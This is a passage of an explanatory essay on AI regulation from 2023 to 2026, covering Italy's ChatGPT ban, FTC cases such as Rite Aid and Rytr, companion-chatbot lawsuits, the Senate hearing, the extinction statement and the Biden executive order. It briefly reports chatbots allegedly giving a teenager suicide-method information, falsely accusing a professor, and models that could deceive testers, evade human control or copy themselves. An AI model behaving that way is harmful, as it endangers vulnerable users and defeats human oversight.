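OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. A privacy regulator had kept the product off the market in one country for about four weeks. The pause letter, which had 30,000 signatories, led to no such restriction anywhere, although the regulator's action did not stop OpenAI from training models.

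The Garante could move so quickly partly because it did not have to show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone in Italy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Garante enforces, a company breaks the law if it processes personal data without a legal basis, even if nobody is harmed.

The penalty came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The regulator found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told users too little and had not checked ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign the regulator had ordered in 2023. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the authority as saying that the lack of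 age checks could expose children under 13 to answers unsuited to their development.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision entirely. The court ruled only on which authority had the power to impose the fine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main European establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings.

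The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. Colla replied that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision exists, because otherwise nobody could know which regulator was competent without first deciding what kind of violation had occurred. Other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland without protest.

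No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. The judgment does not affect the 2023 emergency order, which changed what Italian users saw within a month. The fine, by contrast, took 19 months to impose and was then annulled. The GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights.

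### What makes a practice unfair

US agencies had no comparable privacy law to enforce against OpenAI. The FTC relies largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is the simpler charge because it mostly requires a misleading claim. Unfairness can apply even when a company hasn't misled anyone, which makes it more useful against a badly run AI system.

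The commission's staff investigate, and the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint. Most companies then settle and accept an order that binds them for years. If a company fights, the commission has to prove its case, and a court can overturn the result.

Congress has deliberately limited the unfairness power. In the 1970s the commission used it against whatever it thought contrary to public policy, which alarmed legislators, as a later history by the FTC concedes. The commission responded with a policy statement, FTC (1980), whose main test Congress wrote into law in 1994. An injury to consumers makes a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

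1. It is substantial.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The commissioners said in 1980 that substantial injury usually means lost money or an unwarranted risk to health and safety. They ruled out "trivial or merely speculative harms" and said that emotional distress would not ordinarily be enough. In a footnote that matters for AI, they added that an injury can also be substantial if it does a small harm to a great many people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm.

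The FTC also described refusing a petition to require fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants, which scientists suspected of damaging the ozone layer. It left the matter to scientific and legislative bodies with more relevant expertise. Bostrom used the thinning of the ozone layer as his example of a global danger that humanity could endure, and the FTC evidently thought even that was a poor fit for consumer law.

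### The Rite Aid case

The FTC's December 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows the kind of AI use that existing law can address. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops to catch people it suspected of theft. Staff uploaded pictures of suspects to a database, under instructions to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the company kept tens of thousands of them. Software compared camera images of every customer with the database and sent an alert to an employee's phone when its confidence in a match passed a threshold. The alert included both pictures and an instruction, but usually not the confidence score. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

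Many of the pictures were blurred or badly lit, and the system made obvious mistakes. According to the FTC (2023), one picture uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops across the country.

To show *substantial injury*, the commission said that after false alerts, staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families or employers, turned them away without their medicines and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. They called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Much of this injury was humiliation, which by itself would be a weak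 basis for an unfairness case, but the searches, the refused medicines and the risk of wrongful arrest were more concrete harms.

Customers could not reasonably *avoid* the injury because Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras and forbade its staff to do so. On whether *benefits* outweighed the harm, the complaint merely asserts that they did not. The commission accused Rite Aid of using the technology without reasonable precautions. Even if Rite Aid had replied that catching thieves keeps prices down, it would have been hard to argue that customers benefited from the lack of testing or training. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme had identified only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

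The evidence on race was more indirect. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, which made them more likely to be wrong. The commission could not give the error rate for any group because Rite Aid had never tested for it and, in the months the commission examined, staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

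Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations. The settlement announced by the FTC barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them, and to notify people if it put them in such a database again. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-society group, called the case "groundbreaking" in EPIC's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* (2023).

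The case depended on people who could say what had happened to them. Their complaints to the company proved the injury and showed that Rite Aid knew about it. An agency that has to show a substantial injury, connect it to one company's conduct and weigh it against the benefits will look for harms that leave such evidence. This disadvantages people worried about extinction, and also some critics of present harms. Gebru and colleagues accused the pause letter's signatories of ignoring several harms. Some of these, such as worker exploitation and data theft, have victims who can come forward. Others, such as the pollution of public information and the concentration of power, injure almost everybody slightly, which makes it difficult to build a complaint around them even though the 1980 footnote allows it.

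### How far "likely to cause" reaches

The FTC can sometimes act before an injury occurs, because Congress defined an unfair practice as one that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury.

The best test of it came from LabMD, a small medical laboratory. An employee had installed file-sharing software on her work computer to download music, and the software exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company, Tiversa, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD declined, Tiversa reported the laboratory to the FTC. Nobody could show that any patient had suffered identity theft, or that any outsider had obtained the file except Tiversa and a professor who got a copy from Tiversa.

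The commission nevertheless held that LabMD's poor security was likely to cause substantial injury. It read "likely" to mean a significant risk, so a practice could be unfair if the potential injury was large, even if its probability was low. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit appeals court wrote that "likely" could not reasonably include "something that has a low likelihood", and suspended the order until it could hear the full case.

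The two readings give different results for AI. Suppose a product has a one in a thousand chance of seriously injuring ten million people. That averages out to 10,000 victims, so the practice could be unfair under the commission's reading. It could not be under the judges' reading, because an outcome with a probability of 0.1% is not likely in any ordinary sense. The commission was multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, much as Bengio recommended when he defended the pause letter. The judges took "likely" to mean roughly "probable", and even Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity would fall short of that.

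The judges never settled the point. In their final ruling in 2018, which Midpage summarises, they assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct was unfair and struck down the order because it was too vague. A future commission could try the broader reading again, but it would have to prove that a particular company's conduct created the risk, with better evidence than an executive's guess, and that the risk outweighed the model's benefits to consumers. I know of no AI case in which the FTC has come close to proving this.

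### What changed after January 2025

The agencies' promise ended when the officials who had made it left. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed the order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The following Monday, the EEOC took down its AI documents (Cullen, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, 2025). They included advice from May 2022 on hiring software that screens out disabled people and advice from May 2023 on checking whether such software disadvantages a protected group (Cooley, *Gone but Not Forgotten*, 2025). The commission's main AI pages, which had carried its joint enforcement statements, were still missing in March 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

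Removing the advice did not change the law. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the documents only helped employers understand how existing doctrine applied to algorithms. Workers can still sue, and Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* notes that some have. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision or how it treated other applicants, while an agency with investigative powers can find out. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group. Discrimination by hiring software usually takes this form, because few employers deliberately program it to reject a group such as women.

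At the FTC, the change also applied to finished cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the commission to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the first of these orders, which was against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant.

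Rytr offered a tool for drafting testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the commission, then under Khan, charged that the tool produced false reviews that could deceive shoppers. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. By December 2025 only two of the commission's five seats were filled, by Ferguson and fellow Republican Mark Meador, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes their objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

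The objection has some force, because Rytr's software could injure shoppers only if a customer posted a false review, and a business can also use a drafting tool honestly. But the law covers practices that are likely to cause injury, and a tool that invents details for product reviews has fewer honest uses than a general writing assistant. Lawyers mostly read the decision as a sign of how the commission would handle future cases. According to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), it ruled out cases that rest mainly on speculative misuse by others. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) predicted that the commission would require evidence of consumer harm before it alleged unfairness.

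That would limit the commission's ability to act against possible future harms without ending its work on AI. It continued to sue companies that made false claims about AI products, and it had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children three months before it released Rytr from its order.

### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character and continues the relationship across conversations. Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first prominent lawsuit over one in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life that February, aged 14, after months of intimate conversations with a character on the service Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company, arguing that they had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards or warnings.

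Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She also held that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This allowed claims under ordinary product liability law, which Kapoor and Narayanan had recommended instead of a pause. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so those cases will not produce a verdict on who was responsible.

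Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had violated its terms by evading its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so a jury has to decide how much a chatbot contributed, but the plaintiffs have transcripts, which are unusually direct evidence of how a product affected one person.

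On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, limit children's use of them and make money from them. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission issued the orders under its power to gather information for studies, so they did not accuse anybody of breaking the law. The answers can still lead to enforcement. All three commissioners then in office, all Republicans, voted in favour. Two of them, Ferguson and Meador, cancelled the Rytr order that December.

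They could do both without contradiction. Children fit the unfairness test better than almost anyone else, since a 13-year-old cannot reasonably be expected to avoid a product built to hold his attention. The 1980 policy statement cites a 1973 case in which a distributor left free sample razor blades where small children could find them. Such a risk could support a finding of unfairness without proof that a child had been cut.

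California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must maintain and publish a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. Operators must start reporting annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on who runs an agency. The law is use-based, covering any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs, whatever its size, and exempting those that only provide customer service.

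In 2025, federal agencies became less willing to act against discrimination by algorithms and more willing to act against AI's harm to children, although both are present harms with identifiable victims. This was probably partly because Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about discrimination law before anyone applied it to software. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination met similar opposition. The parties had no such disagreement about protecting children, and many in both believed they had acted too late on social media. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies about harm to children. Two months later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

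The other groups in the debate also had little reason to object. Civil-society groups had long wanted companies to be held responsible for their products, and existential-risk advocates gained an example of developers who could not reliably control their models. For the companies, reminders and crisis protocols cost far less than limits on training and do not obviously slow them in a race with China. Child safety later became one of the strongest arguments against federal preemption of state AI laws.

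Stricter remedies had less support. On the day he signed Senate Bill 243, Newsom vetoed another bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots.

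## The extinction statement and the first US policy response

On 16 May 2023, three weeks after four agency heads promised to enforce existing law against AI companies, a Senate subcommittee met to discuss whether Congress should write new law. Senator Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chair, opened the hearing with a recorded speech that ChatGPT had written and other software read in an imitation of his voice. He then listed harms that people had already suffered, including housing discrimination, impersonation fraud and harassment of women, and said the loss of millions of jobs was perhaps his biggest nightmare.

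The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, the New York University psychologist who had signed the pause letter. All three wanted regulation, but they differed on what should be regulated.

### Three proposals in one hearing

Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. A register would only tell the government which models exist, whereas a licensing body can refuse permission. At the hearing, Altman spoke of licences. He wanted independent audits, tests for dangerous capabilities (such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers), and a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

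When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the licensing scheme would cover, Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computation used in training. He would have preferred to define the dangerous abilities, and gave two offhand examples, manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. He also said the licences were meant for much more powerful future systems, so the scheme might not have covered anything OpenAI was selling at the time.

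Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules based on how AI is used. Congress would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and would publish assessments of high-risk uses, including tests for bias. She thought existing regulators could do most of this, though she agreed that they lacked money and powers. She warned that a company cannot use AI as a "shield" when it discriminates in lending or hiring, much as Lina Khan of the FTC had in April.

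Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main difficulty with this plan to regulate AI by use. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so legislators would have to decide what a general-purpose model is for. Altman's plan avoids that problem but leaves small programs unregulated.

Marcus spent much of his time criticizing the companies. He said their preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anybody should, given the money involved. OpenAI had promised to work without needing a financial return, and seven years later it was, in his words, "largely beholden to Microsoft". Microsoft had kept its chatbot Sydney on the market after Sydney advised a journalist to get divorced. Marcus wanted a safety review, modelled on the approval of new medicines, before any company released a system to about 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. His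 evidence was mostly about present harms, such as a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, but his proposals were closer to Altman's than to IBM's.

Extinction hardly came up in the session. Blumenthal read out a sentence that Altman had written in 2015, before OpenAI existed, which said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered a question about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but did not describe how. Towards the end, he said it was appropriate to have spent most of the session on current risks, but that senators should also make time for the risks of more capable systems.

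### Twenty-two words on extinction

Two weeks later Altman signed a much blunter warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May. The signatories wanted the prevention of human extinction by AI to become "a global priority", on a par with work against society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The 22-word statement deliberately contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The pause letter had shown the problem, since many of its signatories disagreed with the pause. Hendrycks called the new statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had admitted their fears only in private.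 The statement still left room for misunderstanding. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it and then partly retracted his endorsement, explaining that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not about the word "extinction".

More than 350 people initially signed the statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face had signed either.

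The centre's web page displays 50 leading signatories. Judging by their listed affiliations, 20 worked for companies that develop AI models. Most of the others were academics, and the rest included a congressman, a former UN disarmament official and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. But three of the first five names belong to chief executives, and journalists led with them. Roose's headline was about industry leaders, and he remarked on the "unusual position" of people who warn against a technology while racing each other to build it.

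The executives' signatures gave the warning insider credibility but also made it easier to dismiss as salesmanship. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept releasing and improving something they found so frightening, since AI, unlike a tsunami, is something people can choose to stop. She quoted Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, who compared the executives to a villain in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo* and said they point at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

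Altman had given the senators a partial answer to Goudarzi's question. He said releasing weak systems early gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that building a very powerful one in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. That is a reason to release models gradually if somebody is going to build them anyway, but not a reason for OpenAI to be one of the builders.

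### The regulatory-capture argument

Critics soon turned their suspicion of the executives into an argument about regulation. It has three premises:

1. Warnings of extinction advertise the product, because a machine that might end civilisation must be very powerful.
2. Licences, the remedy that Altman proposed, burden small companies more than large ones.
3. Executives who sound the alarm become the government's advisers on what to do about it.

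Some critics argue that rules based on the fear of extinction will serve the leading companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported a version of this argument on the day the statement appeared. It cited the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. It also noted that Facebook had asked for regulation and was then included when legislators wrote the laws.

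The premise about advertising is probably true of some customers and investors, but it does not explain well where the warnings came from. Thirty of the 50 leading signatories did not work for a company that builds models, and most of them had nothing to sell. Some had indirect interests (Bill Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor), but it is hard to see what a climate scientist would gain from ChatGPT's reputation. Altman's 2015 warning also came seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even Marcus, who distrusted OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him. A sincere warning can still have a commercial benefit.

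The critics' concerns about licences had support from the witnesses themselves. Marcus warned that any new agency risked regulatory capture, because the burden might be so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Altman said much the same and wanted to spare start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. A threshold does this fairly well for companies that train small models, and a company that can afford one of the world's largest training runs can usually afford an audit too. The stronger objection is that licensing would favour companies that keep their models private. If an agency withdraws a licence, OpenAI can switch its model off, but a developer that has let the public download a model cannot recall the copies. That disadvantage may be one reason why Meta's leaders, who had chosen a more open approach, did not sign the extinction statement.

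There is good evidence that executives gained access to policymakers. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice-President Harris that month. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Several senators saw a danger that the companies might dominate a new agency. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that agencies usually end up captured by the interests they regulate, and he wanted to let injured people sue the companies instead. Blumenthal warned that without scientific expertise the government could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them". Congress did not create an agency or a licensing requirement. Ted Lieu, the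 congressman who had signed the extinction statement, said in 2024 that he could not legislate on the basis of fear alone and needed to know what harm he was trying to stop.

The companies' later conduct weakens this form of the argument. If they had wanted licences to keep out rivals, they should have kept asking for them. Instead, OpenAI lobbied in Brussels to soften the EU's AI Act and opposed a California bill on frontier models in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. IBM and Meta led a lobbying campaign in Washington against strict rules for frontier models, with support from Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz.

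A different version of the charge fits these facts better. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the German group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the companies wanted to avoid binding rules altogether. Tobacco executives had held off regulation by asking for more research into harms scientists had already found. In his account, AI executives talked about future harms to make present ones look small. He points out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and within seconds praised the voluntary rules companies had accepted in the United States.

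Kayser-Bril shows that the warning reached a powerful politician, but he gives little evidence of a strategy. He treats the pause letter as part of the strategy, although no chief executive of a leading laboratory signed it and Altman criticised it before the Senate. He also has to explain why, if the nuclear industry always played down its dangers, AI companies expected to gain by exaggerating theirs. The cartel version, in which the companies wanted a binding licence, contradicts the delay version, in which they wanted to avoid one. Researchers later tried to measure whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms, which is a separate question.

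### Who paid the policy staff

In October 2023 the suspicion spread from companies to philanthropists. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows worked through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute. The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated Bordelon's finding that they included staff in the offices of the three senators who led on AI for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and someone from OpenAI in Blumenthal's office.

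Critics complained that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules on present harms. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bristow and colleagues record a more general resentment among ethics researchers, who saw safety researchers as better organised and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some safety researchers denied that they had more resources.

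Open Philanthropy itself described the *Technology Policy Fellowship* as a way to train people in AI and biotechnology policy and help them find a host in Washington, where they would work full-time for six or twelve months. On this view, the fellows supplied technical knowledge that the government lacked and that Blumenthal had said agencies needed. Fortune (2023) wrote that the organisation was "covertly" wielding influence, but the word was too strong, because Open Philanthropy published the size of its grant for the 2022 fellows, $2,869,940. Still, a voter who phoned a senator's office would probably not have known who paid the person advising on AI.

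Scientific societies have funded congressional fellows for decades. This case was different because one funder with a definite view of AI risk paid for so many of the few people in Congress who understood the subject. Fellows can influence a bill without pushing a policy, because someone who has spent years thinking about engineered pandemics will notice different clauses from someone who has represented tenants. Bordelon showed that the fellows had access to the negotiations. Finding out what they changed would require comparing drafts of particular bills.

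The programme has since closed, but the dispute over the network's influence has continued, with criticism now coming from the right. In 2023, most people who feared that influence were worried about discrimination and corporate power. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revisited Horizon's funding in 2025. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a polemical 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, accuses wealthy donors of using groups such as the Center for AI Safety to disguise their own aims as "safety". The Bull Moose Project is a right-wing populist group that sides with President Trump in his dispute with Anthropic.

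### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The first policy to come out of these months was a set of promises. On 21 July Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments on safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to:

- have insiders and outsiders test models before release
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
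- protect unreleased models from theft
- let outsiders report weaknesses
- develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated content
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- research social risks such as bias and threats to privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

Most of the eight promises concern how a developer handles a powerful model, which suited existential-risk advocates and national-security officials. They mention discrimination only as a topic for research, so a company could keep all eight and still sell software that unlawfully discriminates against job applicants.

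Reactions collected by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, were nonetheless fairly warm on both sides. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, called the commitments a "modest, but necessary, step". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the testing and labelling but wanted enforceable duties, including on bias. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said voluntary commitments were not enough for the largest technology companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, liked the process better than the content.

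Critics were right that the commitments would be hard to enforce. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have struggled to prove that a company had tested too little when nobody had specified how much testing was enough. The commitments also show why companies' access to policymakers matters to the argument about regulatory capture. The White House negotiated the commitments with the companies they would bind, and they included no licensing requirement, government audits or penalties.

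### What the executive order contained

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further and addressed concerns of every group in the debate. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by naming fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction. Four of its eight guiding principles are about workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

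The order covered loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Special rules applied to these models. Biden's officials included three examples of such a threat: a model could make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example restates the fear behind the extinction statement as something a tester could look for. Of the two abilities Altman had listed for Ossoff in May, biological weapons and mass persuasion, only biological weapons appear among these examples.

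Because nobody had a reliable test for these abilities, the order used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. It set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which no model known at the time had reached. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The reports had to cover training plans, protection against theft and safety test results.

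The main provisions divide roughly as follows:

| Frame | Main provisions | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reports on models above 10^26 operations, including safety tests | Developers |
| National security | Lower threshold for biological models; checks on orders for synthetic DNA; reports on foreign customers who rent American computing power for large models | Developers, cloud companies, researchers with federal funding |
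| Present harms | Guidance against discrimination in housing, public benefits and hiring by federal contractors; principles for employers on surveillance and job losses; protection for patients, consumers and private data | Mostly federal agencies |
| Benefits and competition | Easier visas for AI specialists; computing power for researchers; help for small developers | Federal agencies |

The first two rows overlap because a single report could alert officials both to a model that helps terrorists and to one that deceives its testers.

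Civil-society groups did well by number of pages, but less well by the measure in the last column. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the order applied mainly to government and not to private companies. A president cannot create a new right to sue a landlord or an employer, so on present harms Biden could do little more than tell agencies to write guidance and to use AI carefully themselves. For the reporting duty, he could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. The people worried about catastrophe therefore got a short section containing a legal duty, partly because Congress had long ago given presidents strong powers over national security and much weaker ones over discrimination by software.

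That duty was still far less than Altman had requested. A developer above the threshold had to report its model and test results to the government, but it did not need permission to train or release a model, and the order itself would not have stopped a release, however bad the results were.

### Revocation

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). One of the three officials in charge of the review was David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, who later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

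The reporting duty lapsed at once. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not finished it. Some of the guidance on discrimination disappeared within days, including the EEOC's advice on hiring software. Neither side had obtained a statute, so revoking the order was enough to undo the gains of both. The figure of 10^26 operations outlasted the order because California's legislators later used it to define the frontier models covered by a state law.

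## The international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The first of four international AI summits opened two days after Biden signed his executive order. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and campaign groups at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss AI safety. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. None produced a binding agreement, but many of the same governments agreed a joint text each time, so the texts are a fairly good record of how their descriptions of AI harm changed.

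| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Of the US, UK and China | Severe future harms mentioned | Present harms mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Loss of privacy, unequal access, energy use |
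| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | China | None | Market concentration, unreliable information, effects on jobs, energy use |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | All three | None | Energy use, unequal access |

### Bletchley Park

Three of the five objectives that Sunak's government set for the first summit were about frontier AI. The agreed text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is broader. The governments acknowledged that AI was already in use in housing, employment and justice, and they called bias, privacy and human rights "critically important". They then singled out frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control, but they did not mention extinction. The work they said they would do, such as shared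 research and better safety tests, addressed only frontier risks.

On the second day a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of frontier AI. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants suggested going much further by turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training, and presuming a model dangerous until proved safe. The last idea is close to the pause letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The British hosts listed these proposals for Korea and France to take up.

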